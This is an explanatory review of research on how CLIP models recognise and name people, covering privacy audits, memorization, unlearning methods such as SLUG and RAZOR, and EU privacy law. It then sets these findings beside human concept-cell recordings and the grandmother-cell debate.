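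The high detection rate on CC3M may also depend partly on the names. Almost all other names had been removed from the captions, so the celebrity's name was probably the only full name on the list that the text encoder had seen in training. CLIP could have picked it for that reason, whatever the face. Li, Cheng and Jia propose in *TUNI* that an auditor can infer whether a person was in CLIP's training data from text alone, without a photograph. A familiar name is still evidence about the training data, but a test of face recognition needs other familiar names on the list.

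### From photographs to an unknown name

Webster and Furon (2025), in *Multi-modal Identity Extraction*, repeated the earlier audit on a larger scale, with about 7,000 people whose names appear in LAION-2B and 1,000 who served as outsiders. With a threshold that allowed false alarms for 1% of the outsiders, the audit detected 45% to 55% of the people in the training data, depending on the model. With false alarms limited to 0.25%, it detected only 14% to 21%.

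Using a list of about a million names from Wikipedia raised the second range to between 25% and 36%, even with ten photographs per person. Webster and Furon think a short list causes false alarms when the real name is the only one that fits the person's apparent ethnicity or gender. These figures are rough because 0.25% of 1,000 outsiders is only two or three people.

In a harder test, the researchers started with photographs without names. They again used CLIP's votes to choose a name, from the Wikipedia list and the names of everyone in the test. The program gave an answer only if the top name led the runner-up by a large enough margin. The table shows the percentage of people it named when the researchers set this margin so that 99.5% or 95% of its answers were right. "All photographs" means several hundred per person on average.

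| Model | Training data | 99.5% right, all photographs | 95% right, all photographs | 95% right, ten photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 32.5 | 47.4 | 41.7 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 23.2 | 41.9 | 34.2 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | LAION-2B | 15.9 | 41.8 | 34.1 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 0.7 | 38.6 | 30.0 |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp | 16.5 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp | 1.9 | 24.9 | 13.2 |

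This is better evidence that CLIP connects names with faces, because the list contains thousands of other names from the training captions. An attacker can name about a third of the people almost without error only with ViT-G/14. At 99.5%, the program is allowed only one mistake in 200 answers, so a few confident errors can bring the result close to zero. This probably happened with ViT-H/14.

Webster and Furon also identified some people without a list of names. They trained a language model to write captions for a person's photographs, using CLIP's similarity score as the reward. With CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, the captions included the right name for 11% to 13% of 4,000 people.

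#### Models trained on blurred faces

DataComp's creators blurred faces before training to protect privacy, yet the last two rows of the table show that their models can still name people. To find out what the models were using, Webster and Furon changed the test photographs. In this comparison, the DataComp ViT-L/14 named 36.3% of people from the original pictures, 2.1% from tight crops of the face and 0.3% when the face was heavily blurred. (All three figures are for 95% precision.)

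The model evidently used both the face and details around it, such as hair. But blurring the test photographs hurt recognition more than it should have if the model had learned to recognise people only from what surrounds a blurred face. Webster and Furon conclude that the blurring in the training data was probably too weak. The software that located the faces may also have missed some.

### A neuron, a name and a photograph

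CLIP can name many people who have no neuron of their own, and finding a neuron for a person doesn't show that CLIP can name them. Researchers identify person neurons from the images that activate them, but they test naming by examining CLIP's output, as in the celebrity test and the audits.

Recognising a person is different from memorising a photograph. CLIP could learn someone's appearance from 50 pictures and recognise them in a new one without retaining anything specific to one picture. The audits can't easily distinguish the two, because their test photographs come from the web and some may be in the training data. Testing with photographs taken after the training data was collected would avoid this overlap.

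Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, measure the memorization of particular image-caption pairs by comparing a model f, trained with a pair, and a model g, trained without it. For an image I and its caption T, they first calculate how well each model aligns the two:

A = sim(I, T) − mean sim(I, t) − mean sim(i, T)

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and t and i are captions and images that neither model trained on. The memorization score is A(f) − A(g). For example, if f gives the pair a similarity of 0.60, g gives it 0.35, and both averages are 0.10 in each model, the alignments are 0.40 and 0.15, so the score is 0.25. A picture of a dog with the caption "a dog" may have a high similarity in both models, in which case its score is near zero.

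Training two models for every pair would take too much computation, so Wang and colleagues left out thousands of pairs at once. They trained the models on COCO, a fairly small collection of captioned photographs. They gave wrong captions to 500 of 5,000 test pairs, and those 500 had an average memorization score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the rest. Similar pictures don't help a model match an image to a wrong caption, so the model has to store something about that pair. The text encoder contributed more to memorization than the image encoder did.

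Wang and colleagues also report that neurons in early layers tend to respond to groups of images, while those in later layers memorize individual examples. This is direct evidence of memorization, but the models were trained for 100 passes over COCO, and the study isn't about faces. For people, the closest evidence comes from the CC3M models trained on one picture per celebrity. If those models recognised the face and not just the name, they must have learned the face from that one picture.

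### Removing one person from a trained model

Someone who finds that a model can name them may want that ability removed. Retraining the model without their pictures would be very expensive, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which remove chosen information from a trained model.

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, change only one layer. They collect between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned pictures of the person, along with about 7,900 other pairs. For each layer, they calculate the gradient of two losses. One measures how well the model matches the person's pictures to their captions, and the other how well it matches everything else. They look for a layer where the first gradient is large compared with the layer's weights,

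importance = ‖∇L_forget‖ / ‖θ‖

and where the two gradients point in nearly unrelated directions. A change that weakens the link to the person's name should then do little damage elsewhere. The method, SLUG, calculates the gradient once and searches for a step large enough to remove the name.

The table compares percent accuracy after SLUG and two methods that can change weights throughout the model. Gradient ascent repeatedly pushes the person's pictures and captions apart, and selective synaptic dampening weakens the weights that matter most for those pictures and captions.

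| Method | Person to forget | 100 CelebA celebrities | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 61.4 | 60.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 53.9 | 60.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0 | 36.0 | 51.8 |
| SLUG | 0.0 | 58.3 | 60.0 |

SLUG hardly affects ImageNet accuracy but lowers celebrity recognition by three points, so testing on ImageNet alone would miss this kind of damage. The drop would make sense if CLIP represents different people with some of the same features, as with the neuron that Trump and Pence share.

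In *RAZOR*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) argue that changing a single layer may not be enough when several layers hold the information. Their method scores layers and attention heads in a similar way, changes several of them, and adds more until the model has forgotten enough. Given two captions for each LAION-400M picture, CLIP still chose the forgotten one 40% of the time after RAZOR and 48% after SLUG, so both results are no better than guessing. The methods differed more clearly in accuracy on the pictures CLIP should still recognise, which was 94% after RAZOR and 88% after SLUG.

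RAZOR also lowered LLaVA-1.6's recognition of ten celebrities from 97.3% to an average of 2.2%. Ranjan and colleagues describe the model's other abilities as nearly unchanged, although its score on one perception test fell by about 9%.

A model that scores zero on a list of names may still retain the information. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the image encoder removed identities more effectively than retraining the whole model. The paper's attack nevertheless succeeded against both SLUG and RAZOR. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found that models that had forgotten facts about someone could often still identify that person or connect pictures and text about them. Reducing one of these risks sometimes increased another.

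In models that answer questions, some of this information is stored outside the image encoder. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) locates personal facts, such as where someone lives, in the early and middle layers of the language model. The models learned these facts through extra training, so facts learned from the web could be stored differently. CLIP has no such language model, so editing its image encoder may remove a face from CLIP but leave a chatbot's knowledge of the person in place.

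### Scraped faces and the law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers photographs of identifiable people, including public ones. Under its recital 51, a photograph counts as biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that can identify or authenticate a particular person. Article 9 generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Training CLIP on holiday pictures may therefore fall under different rules from using it to identify a stranger.

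Article 5 of the EU's AI Act also bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras. It is less clear whether the ban could cover a general collection of captioned images not assembled for recognising faces.

Hintersdorf and colleagues describe how regulators acted against two companies that trained face recognition systems. Several countries fined Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of facial images. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the models it had trained on users' pictures without their specific consent.

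Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. Hintersdorf and colleagues doubt that this would work for web-scale datasets, because finding one person's pictures takes too much effort. They suggest using their audit as evidence in court and to support demands for deletion.

The strength of such evidence would depend on who uses the audit. Suppose it detects 55% of people in the training data and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, roughly the best result when Webster and Furon repeated it. If half the people who try it were in the data, about 98% of positive results are correct, but if only one in 100 were, about 36% are. A negative result would not clear the company either, because the CC3M audit missed three-quarters of the people who appeared only once, as many private individuals might.

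## Brain recordings: concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe

Concept cells are in the medial temporal lobe, the part of the brain containing the hippocampus, the amygdala and the surrounding cortex. A concept cell may fire when a person sees different photographs of one celebrity, reads the celebrity's name or hears it. The recordings come from hospital patients and cover a few dozen of about a billion neurons at a time, which is one reason researchers still disagree about what the cells do.

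### How the recordings are made

Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures begin, but they have to find it first. If scans and scalp electrodes don't locate it, surgeons insert thin, hollow probes into several suspected areas and monitor the patient for up to a couple of weeks. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers use these probes to record single neurons. They run a bundle of wires, each 40 micrometres thick, through a probe so that the ends stick out a few millimetres beyond its tip. The wires can pick up the neurons' electrical pulses, or spikes.

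One wire usually picks up several neurons, and a program separates them by the shape of their spikes. In a 16-minute recording, one wire in the hippocampus picked up 17,439 spikes. About 4% came from a neuron that responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and 1% from a neuron that responded to the Taj Mahal. Before the program separated the spikes, the others completely hid the response to the Taj Mahal. When the program can't separate the neurons, researchers report their combined activity as a multi-unit, so a "unit" can be either a single neuron or a multi-unit.

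Nobody knows in advance what a given neuron will respond to, so the researchers start with a screening session. They show the patient about 100 pictures in random order, six times each, for one second at a time. The patient presses a key to indicate whether each picture shows a person. The session takes about half an hour. Within a few hours, the researchers run further tests based on the pictures that drew a response.

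### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry neurons

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used this procedure with eight patients. After each screening session, they showed three to eight new views of every subject whose picture had triggered a response, with different clothes, poses and backgrounds. Over 21 test sessions they recorded 993 units, 343 of them single neurons. A unit counted as responsive if a picture raised its firing more than five standard deviations above its normal level. Of the 993 units, 132 met this criterion, and these responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures.

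One neuron in the left hippocampus fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, with nearly five spikes per picture on average. It barely fired for most of the other 80 pictures, including photographs of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a neuron in the right hippocampus fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, but not for pictures of Catwoman that didn't show Berry. It also fired for the written words "Halle Berry", which share no visual features with her face.

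To measure invariance, Quian Quiroga and colleagues calculated, in effect, how often a picture of the unit's subject produced more spikes than a picture of something else. They repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of pictures and called a unit invariant if its subject scored higher than all 99. Fifty-one units met this criterion: 38 responded to people, six to buildings, five to animals and two to food. Their median score was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Hoang and colleagues used the same score for CLIP neurons.

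The team also showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to pictures of a subject and to its written name, but not to other names. One multi-unit responded to the Sydney Opera House and the words "Sydney Opera", and also to the Baha'i Temple in India. The patient had mistaken the temple for the opera house, so the response matched the building he thought he saw.

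Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different subjects. Six of these were multi-units, so some may have combined two neurons that each responded to one subject. A single neuron can also respond to related subjects. Kubska and Kamiński (2021) report in *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* that the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and suggest that it probably represented the series. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) disagree in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, because the neuron didn't respond to other members of the cast. They think it reflected a personal association between the two actresses.

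### Voices, smells and comparisons

*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (Quian Quiroga, Kraskov and colleagues, 2009) added spoken names to the tests. Each unit was tested with three pictures of its subject, the written name, and the name spoken by a computer voice. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes their description of a neuron in the left hippocampus that responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey in all these forms. It responded more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to nothing else in the test.

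Smells can have the same effect. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (Kehl, Mackay and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 2,416 neurons in 17 patients, who smelled 15 odours and, in most sessions, later saw pictures of their sources. Of the 1,856 neurons tested with both, 66 responded differently to different odours and also to different pictures, about twice as many as expected by chance. These neurons did not necessarily respond to the smell and the picture of the same thing. But one neuron in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word. Another, in the brain's main area for smell, responded to liquorice in all three forms, and also to the smell of anise, a common ingredient of liquorice sweets.

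The response to the written word is much clearer for liquorice than for banana. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the word had no effect, was about 5 in 100 million for liquorice and 7 in 1,000 for banana. Kehl and colleagues had many neurons to choose from, so luck could have played a part in the banana result. They present these two as examples and don't count how many neurons responded in all three ways.

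*Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a patient's task changes a neuron's response. Twelve patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "More expensive?", saw two of four pictures one after the other, and chose the one that answered the question. One neuron responded most strongly to a picture of a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie and the patient had to compare them, the neuron also fired for the strawberry.

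The neuron didn't fire for the strawberry when the patient only had to count red crosses on the screen, or had to compare both pictures with a third thing named in the question. When the question named the tie, the neuron fired for the question and then for both pictures, though neither showed a tie. Of the 61 concept neurons in the study, 33 fired for other pictures when the task required comparing them with the neuron's own concept. This response came about 400 milliseconds later than the usual one. The question "Brighter?", which concerns only how the pictures look, had no significant effect.

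A list of the pictures that activate such a neuron therefore describes it incompletely. The neuron fired at the strawberry because the patient was still thinking about the tie, but someone who saw only the list could conclude that the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

#### A story before sleep

In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (2026), Niediek, Reber and colleagues recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients. After a morning screening session, they chose up to 12 pictures that had evoked neuronal responses and made an illustrated story from them. The patients learned the story that evening, retold it six times, slept with the electrodes still recording, and retold it the next morning.

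In the evening and morning tests, 339 units responded to at least one picture and 314 to exactly one. Of those 314 selective units, 86 also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. The share was 43% in the amygdala, 32% in the hippocampus and 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. The units responded to the names before the patients had seen the story, so the story can't have created the link between name and picture.

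The share of units that respond to a name varies greatly between studies:

| Study | Patients | Units recorded | Pictures in the main test | Responsive or selective units | Also responded to the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | 8 | 993 | about 89 | 132 | 8 (6%) |
| Bausch and colleagues | 12 | 2,512 | 4 | 128 | 61 (48%) |
| Niediek and colleagues | 17 | 1,415 | up to 12 | 314 | 86 (27%) |

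Much of this variation probably comes from the studies' different definitions. Quian Quiroga and colleagues set a high threshold for a response, while Bausch and colleagues required only a moderately stronger response to questions that contained the name.

A neuron is also more likely to count as selective when it is tested with fewer pictures. Suppose a neuron fires for one subject in ten, and one of the test pictures shows such a subject. With three other pictures, it has a 73% chance of not responding to any of them and being counted as selective. With 11 others the chance is 31%, and with 88 it is practically zero. The two later studies chose their pictures from larger screening sets, which gives some protection against this error, but their main tests can't show that a neuron responds to only one subject in a hundred.

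### What a recording session can miss

In the 2005 study, 861 of the 993 units responded to none of the test pictures. Niediek and colleagues point out that any unresponsive unit in their own study might have turned out to be a concept cell if they had shown the right concept. For example, a neuron that responds to a patient's primary school would not respond to a hundred photographs of actors and landmarks. The share of concept cells reported in a study therefore includes only those that responded to the pictures shown.

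The choice of pictures can also make responses seem more common than they are. Researchers often interview patients and include pictures of subjects the patients know well. According to Rey and colleagues, neurons are most likely to respond to pictures of the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers who visit them, followed by celebrities and then strangers. In one patient, a neuron responded to Prince William and Kate Middleton four weeks before their wedding. The patient wasn't particularly interested in the royal family, but the wedding was getting heavy news coverage.

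The samples are also small, and all the patients have epilepsy. Doctors choose the electrode sites for medical reasons, which limits the brain areas researchers can study. Usually only a few of the sites turn out to be involved in the seizures, so disease is less likely to explain the findings. But it is hard to know how closely the proportions of concept cells in these patients match those in healthy brains.

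### Does each concept have its own cell?

In 1967, the neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that single "gnostic units" respond only to particular objects or categories. Two years later, Jerome Lettvin coined the name "grandmother cell" for such neurons, according to *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023). Under the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers's strict definition, quoted by Roy, each unit codes for one familiar thing and doesn't directly help to represent anything else.

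Roy argues that the brain widely uses grandmother cells. The Oprah Winfrey and Saddam Hussein neurons responded to a person in several forms, as a grandmother cell should. He also cites an experiment by Cerf and colleagues in which patients saw two superimposed pictures and tried to make one more visible by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the picture according to the firing of four neurons, each responding most to a different image. The patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%. Roy takes this as evidence that thought alone can activate the right neuron. He adds that such cells would be efficient, because other parts of the brain could read the answer from one cell instead of repeatedly interpreting a pattern across hundreds of thousands of cells.

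Roy's definition is broader than Bowers's, however, because he counts neurons that respond to a whole category, such as faces or houses, as grandmother cells. Bowers's definition excludes a neuron that fires for every face, since it helps to represent many people. Roy reports an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe have this kind of explicit tuning. That is close to the 39% of responsive units (51 of 132) that were invariant in the 2005 study, but those 51 were only about 5% of all the units recorded.

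Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues had already rejected the grandmother-cell interpretation in *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008). They argued for a sparse code, in which each concept activates more than one neuron but only a small share of them, and a neuron may respond to several concepts.

The main argument against each concept having only one neuron is that researchers find concept cells too easily. In 2005, they recorded about 47 units per session and screened with about 94 pictures. If each concept had only one neuron among a billion, the chance of finding even one match in 21 such sessions would be about 1 in 10,000. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* raises the same problem with the hit rate, although it accepts that highly selective neurons seem to exist.

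Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than a million of the billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe represent any one concept, and that each neuron helps to represent between 50 and 150 people or objects. Waydo and colleagues calculated these figures from the numbers of neurons recorded, pictures shown and responses. Concepts would have to share neurons, because if each had a million of its own, a billion neurons could represent only 1,000 concepts, far fewer than most people know.

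But these are upper bounds, as Rey and colleagues stress, because the pictures were familiar and the most selective neurons are the easiest to miss. If a person knew 50,000 concepts and each had 20,000 dedicated neurons, researchers recording from 47 units and showing 94 pictures would expect to find a unit that responds to one of the pictures about once every 11 sessions. They find several per session, but familiar people may be represented by far more neurons than an average concept, which would narrow the gap. The recordings are therefore much stronger evidence against one cell per concept than against many cells that each respond to only one concept.

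Collins and Jin (2006), in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, also tested the 2005 data against the hypothesis. They found that grandmother cells can store information efficiently, but only alongside other cells that represent the input in patterns distributed across many neurons. Rolls (2016), in *Cortical coding*, describes the code in the hippocampus and several other areas as sparse and distributed, with firing rates that vary by degree.

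The neurons that respond to two subjects are direct evidence against the strict definition of a grandmother cell. Defenders of grandmother cells could reply that Aniston and Kudrow belong to one concept, but this is less convincing if the neuron doesn't respond to the rest of the *Friends* cast. Researchers also can't test a neuron with everything a person knows, so no recording can prove that a cell responds to only one concept.

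### Memory or recognition

Arruda and Quian Quiroga argue that concept cells help people remember things but aren't needed to recognise them. One reason is that concept cells respond to a picture after about 300 milliseconds on average, when much of the visual analysis has already taken place. Visual areas that feed into the medial temporal lobe respond after about 100 milliseconds.

Brain damage provides further evidence about what concept cells do. Surgeons treated the epilepsy of a patient known as H.M. by removing the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories, but he did about as well as other people on perceptual tasks. If recognition depended on concept cells, he should have had great difficulty with it. But the surgeons removed whole regions, so his case can't show what the concept cells in particular contributed.

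Concept cells fire more when a patient recognises a picture. Kubska and Kamiński describe a test with a blend of the faces of Bob Marley and Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron that preferred Goldberg fired strongly when the patient reported seeing her, but not when the patient reported seeing Marley. The memory account can also explain this. Other areas may identify the face first, and the concept cell may then fire so that the patient can remember having seen Goldberg.

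Recall can test whether concept cells respond to a subject without a picture of it. When Niediek and colleagues' patients retold the story, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before a picture of their preferred subject appeared than before other pictures. In some examples, firing rose before the patient named the subject, so patients hearing their own voice can't fully explain the increase.

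Neurons can also learn new associations. In an experiment that Kubska and Kamiński describe, Ison and colleagues identified a person that a neuron responded to, then showed the patient that person in front of an unrelated landmark. After a few presentations, neurons began to respond to the landmark alone. If this happened because the landmark reminded the patient of the person, the response should come later than usual. Arruda and Quian Quiroga report that there was no detectable delay in about half the cases, and conclude that the neuron's own tuning had changed.

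They propose that the hippocampus stores such arbitrary links, like the one between a friend and the café where you met, while the outer layers of the brain store general knowledge in ordered categories. Concept cells would act as pointers to details stored elsewhere. One of their examples is a neuron that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the film *Airplane!* They admit that this response could come from knowing a fact about Nielsen or from a memory of watching the film.

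The sleep recordings support part of this account. After patients learned the story, the neurons that responded to its subjects fired together during deep sleep, close enough in time to strengthen the connections between them. But they didn't fire in the order the subjects appeared. Concept cells may therefore help store who and what an event involved, while memory for the order of what happened presumably depends on something else.

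Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus* that certain neurons respond to people who look alike, and that this can be mistaken for a link between concepts. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted activity two standard deviations above the normal level as a response, so many responses could be false alarms. They also consider the reported delay of 438 milliseconds too long for visual processing.

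The first objection seems stronger than the second, since a late response could still depend on appearance. Written and spoken names avoid the problem because they don't look like anyone's face. For neurons tested only with photographs, researchers could compare pairs of strangers who look alike with pairs of colleagues who don't.

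## Comparing CLIP's neurons with concept cells

Goh and colleagues open their article with the 2005 recordings and present CLIP's neurons as similar to the cells found in those patients. They pair unit 244 with the Halle Berry cell, the Trump neuron with a cell that responded to Bill Clinton, and CLIP's *Star Wars* neuron with a *Star Wars* cell.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" says the term "grandmother neuron" doesn't fit CLIP's neurons because they also fire for associated subjects. It cautions that "concept neuron" could encourage people to overinterpret them, and suggests thinking of them instead as a visual version of the topic features in word embeddings.

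The article also quotes Quian Quiroga, who described the cells as the end of a transformation from visual shapes to conceptual information. His original phrase was "conceptual memory-related information", and he then discussed memory. Goh and colleagues explain in a note that they cut this part as less relevant. The cut makes sense in an article about a vision model, but it omits memory, the function Quian Quiroga still considers central to concept cells.

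OpenAI made a stronger claim when it announced the findings, calling the neurons a clue that abstraction may be a "common mechanism" of artificial and natural vision. It also wrote that many of them appear to mirror cells in the medial temporal lobe.

### Selectivity

Goh and colleagues could search millions of images for anything that activates a neuron, while a patient in a concept-cell study sees about a hundred pictures. In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, 25 patients saw 100 pictures ten times each, and 785 of 4,917 units (16%) responded to at least one picture.

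The same procedure would make CLIP's neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose each of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4 fires strongly for one image in 1,000. In a test with 100 random pictures, about 240 neurons would respond to at least one picture, and 95% of those would respond to exactly one. A million images would include about 1,000 that activate each neuron, enough to reveal that a neuron for waste containers also fires for necklaces. Nobody can show a patient a million images, so the published selectivity rates for CLIP's neurons and concept cells aren't comparable.

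*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (2014) points out that only the screening sessions include enough subjects to show how rarely a cell responds. The later tests, which establish that a cell responds to both a picture and a name, include far fewer subjects.

Both fields report responses in standard deviations. Neuroscientists compare a concept cell's firing with its normal level, and the standard deviation measures how much that level varies from moment to moment. But a CLIP neuron has no resting activity and always gives the same activation for the same image, so its standard deviation measures variation between images. The Trump neuron's response of 30 standard deviations therefore doesn't mean it is six times as responsive as a cell that just passes the threshold of five.

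The closest thing to a shared measure is a score from the patient studies that Hoang and colleagues also applied to CLIP. CLIP's neuron for football merchandise scored 0.984, and the median for the 51 invariant human units was 0.94. But Hoang and colleagues tested CLIP against near misses, which is harder than the patient studies' test against mostly unrelated pictures. Random variation in firing can also lower a human cell's score.

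### Written and spoken names

Written names allow a fairer comparison, because both the patient and the image encoder receive the word as a picture. Depending on the study, 6% to 48% of the responsive or selective human units also responded to a name. Goh and colleagues don't give an equivalent share for RN50x4.

Researchers ranked long lists of words by how strongly they activated CLIP's neurons, which revealed a neuron that responds to both "Philadelphia" and "Philip". Patients in the concept cell studies read only a few names. If the Halle Berry cell also fired for "Halley's Comet", a test without similarly spelled words would miss it.

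CLIP has no audio input, so it can't respond to spoken names. Goh and colleagues suggested that the match between the image and text encoders might be analogous to a human neuron responding to a spoken word. The analogy is loose because a typed caption never reaches unit 244, which is in the image encoder, whereas the Oprah Winfrey cell fired when the patient heard Winfrey's name.

### Associated people

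CLIP's Trump neuron also fires for Mike Pence, though more weakly than for Trump, and the Jennifer Aniston cell also fired for Lisa Kudrow. Older studies of patients mostly tested whether a cell responded to a second person, while Goh and colleagues measured how strongly the Trump neuron responded to eleven people.

*Semantic Tuning of Single Neurons in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a preprint, brings the methods closer together. The researchers analysed a cell's firing during the session and chose new pictures by how similar in meaning they were to ones that had already triggered a response. The cells' responses were graded, following what the preprint calls semantic tuning curves, which were steepest in the hippocampus. These graded responses look a lot like the "landscape" that Goh and colleagues described for the Trump neuron.

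Arruda and Quian Quiroga emphasise associations that a smooth curve would not predict. One of their cells responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren, who played opponents of Rocky in the film series, but not to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. They attribute this to the patient's experience. A CLIP neuron that linked Mr. T with Lundgren would presumably respond to Stallone too, because captions for images from those films must mention him often.

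Both findings can be true, because a cell could have a graded response to related subjects and also a few personal associations that fit no general pattern. CLIP has no personal history, so any odd associations in its neurons must come from its training data or from chance.

### Task and attention

CLIP's image encoder receives only a picture. Captions go to the other encoder, so asking a different question doesn't change how the image encoder's neurons respond. But patients can change how a concept cell responds by thinking about something, as with the cell for a tie that fired at a strawberry.

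That effect may be less common than the example suggests. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,109 neurons while 16 patients compared pictures according to questions such as "Bigger?". Of the 597 neurons that distinguished between the pictures, 524 (88%) showed no significant effect of the question. Another 127 neurons distinguished between the questions but not the pictures. Only 50 of the 3,109 responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the question was about brightness.

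Most of the picture-selective cells therefore respond to a picture in much the same way whatever the task, as CLIP's neurons do. But the criterion was strict (p < 0.001), so it could have missed weaker effects of the question. Each session also used only four pictures, chosen because they had already triggered responses.

Reber, Faber and colleagues (2017), in *Single-Neuron Correlates of Conscious Perception in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, found that cells fired for their preferred picture even when patients weren't aware of seeing it, but more weakly, later and with less precise timing. This effect of awareness is harder to compare with CLIP, whose activation for an image is a single map of numbers with no timing to measure.

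### Learning and memory

After patients had seen a person in front of a landmark just a few times, a cell could start responding to the landmark alone. CLIP's weights are fixed during use, so it can't learn this way. The audits of the CC3M models suggest that training can sometimes link a name to a face from a single picture, repeated many times. But these results aren't comparable with the recordings of single cells either, because an audit tests a whole model. A closer comparison would be to train RN50x4 briefly on pictures of Trump in front of an unfamiliar building, then check whether the Trump neuron fires for the building.

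The analogy is weakest when it comes to memory. Concept cells fire when patients retell a story, before a picture of the subject appears. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also describe a report that cells for a particular person fire at pronouns referring to them. This requires the brain to remember from an earlier sentence who "she" is. CLIP's image encoder processes each picture on its own, so it can link a pronoun to a name only if both are in the same image.

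Concept cells may store little about the surrounding event, though. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, researchers recorded 737 units in nine patients, who learned two different stories about each of two people. Arruda and Quian Quiroga cite this study as finding no evidence that the cells encode a particular person in a particular story. If that holds up, a single concept cell's response is more like a CLIP neuron's than discussions of memory suggest, and much of the difference lies in how the rest of the brain uses that response.

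### Multimodal networks and the hippocampus

Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, compared the two systems quantitatively. They used public functional MRI (fMRI) data from five healthy people who had seen 50 pictures from ImageNet categories, 35 times each. fMRI tracks brain activity indirectly, in small blocks of tissue called voxels.

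Voxels don't correspond to a network's neurons, so the researchers used representational similarity analysis. For each pair of pictures, they calculated the difference between the two patterns of brain activity as 1 minus their correlation. They put the results for all 1,225 pairs of the fifty pictures in a table, made a second table the same way from a network's activations, and correlated the two tables. A high correlation means that pictures with similar patterns in the brain also have similar patterns in the network.

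The comparison covered 15 models. Four were multimodal: CLIP, TSM (trained on video, text and audio), and VirTex and ICMLM, which learned from a much smaller set of captioned photographs. Eight were vision-only, including an ordinary ResNet-50 and versions trained to resist small pixel changes or to rely more on shape. The other three were language models, which received each picture's label as text. All the image encoders were based on a ResNet-50.

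The noise ceiling for the hippocampus (the average correlation between different people's tables) was initially −0.012, effectively zero. Choksi and colleagues therefore kept only the voxels with the strongest response to any picture, and chose 30 because the ceiling peaked at about that number. They argue that this doesn't favour any model, which seems right, but the peak may partly be luck because the data are noisy. They also divided the models' scores by the ceiling, so an error in the ceiling would affect every score.

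CLIP did not differ significantly from ResNet-50 in the hippocampus. The researchers suggest that five participants may have been too few. If they used an ordinary two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test across the five participants, the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, so no difference between two models, however large, could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

As a group, the multimodal models matched the hippocampus significantly better than the vision-only and language models did (Welch's t-test, p < 0.05). Their scores reached the noise ceiling, the most variation a model could explain given the noise in the data, which no other group did in any region. The group included VirTex and ICMLM, which makes it less likely that CLIP's huge training set explains the whole result. However, the evidence comes from only five people and 50 pictures.

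#### What population measures leave out

Even a perfect match would be weak evidence about single cells, because neighbouring neurons in the medial temporal lobe usually respond to unrelated things. If one in a thousand of a voxel's neurons fires for Halle Berry and a different one in a thousand fires for the Sydney Opera House, the voxel's total activity is about the same for both. The pictures in Choksi and colleagues' study also didn't pair people with their written names, so the study couldn't test for responses to both, which make concept cells multimodal.

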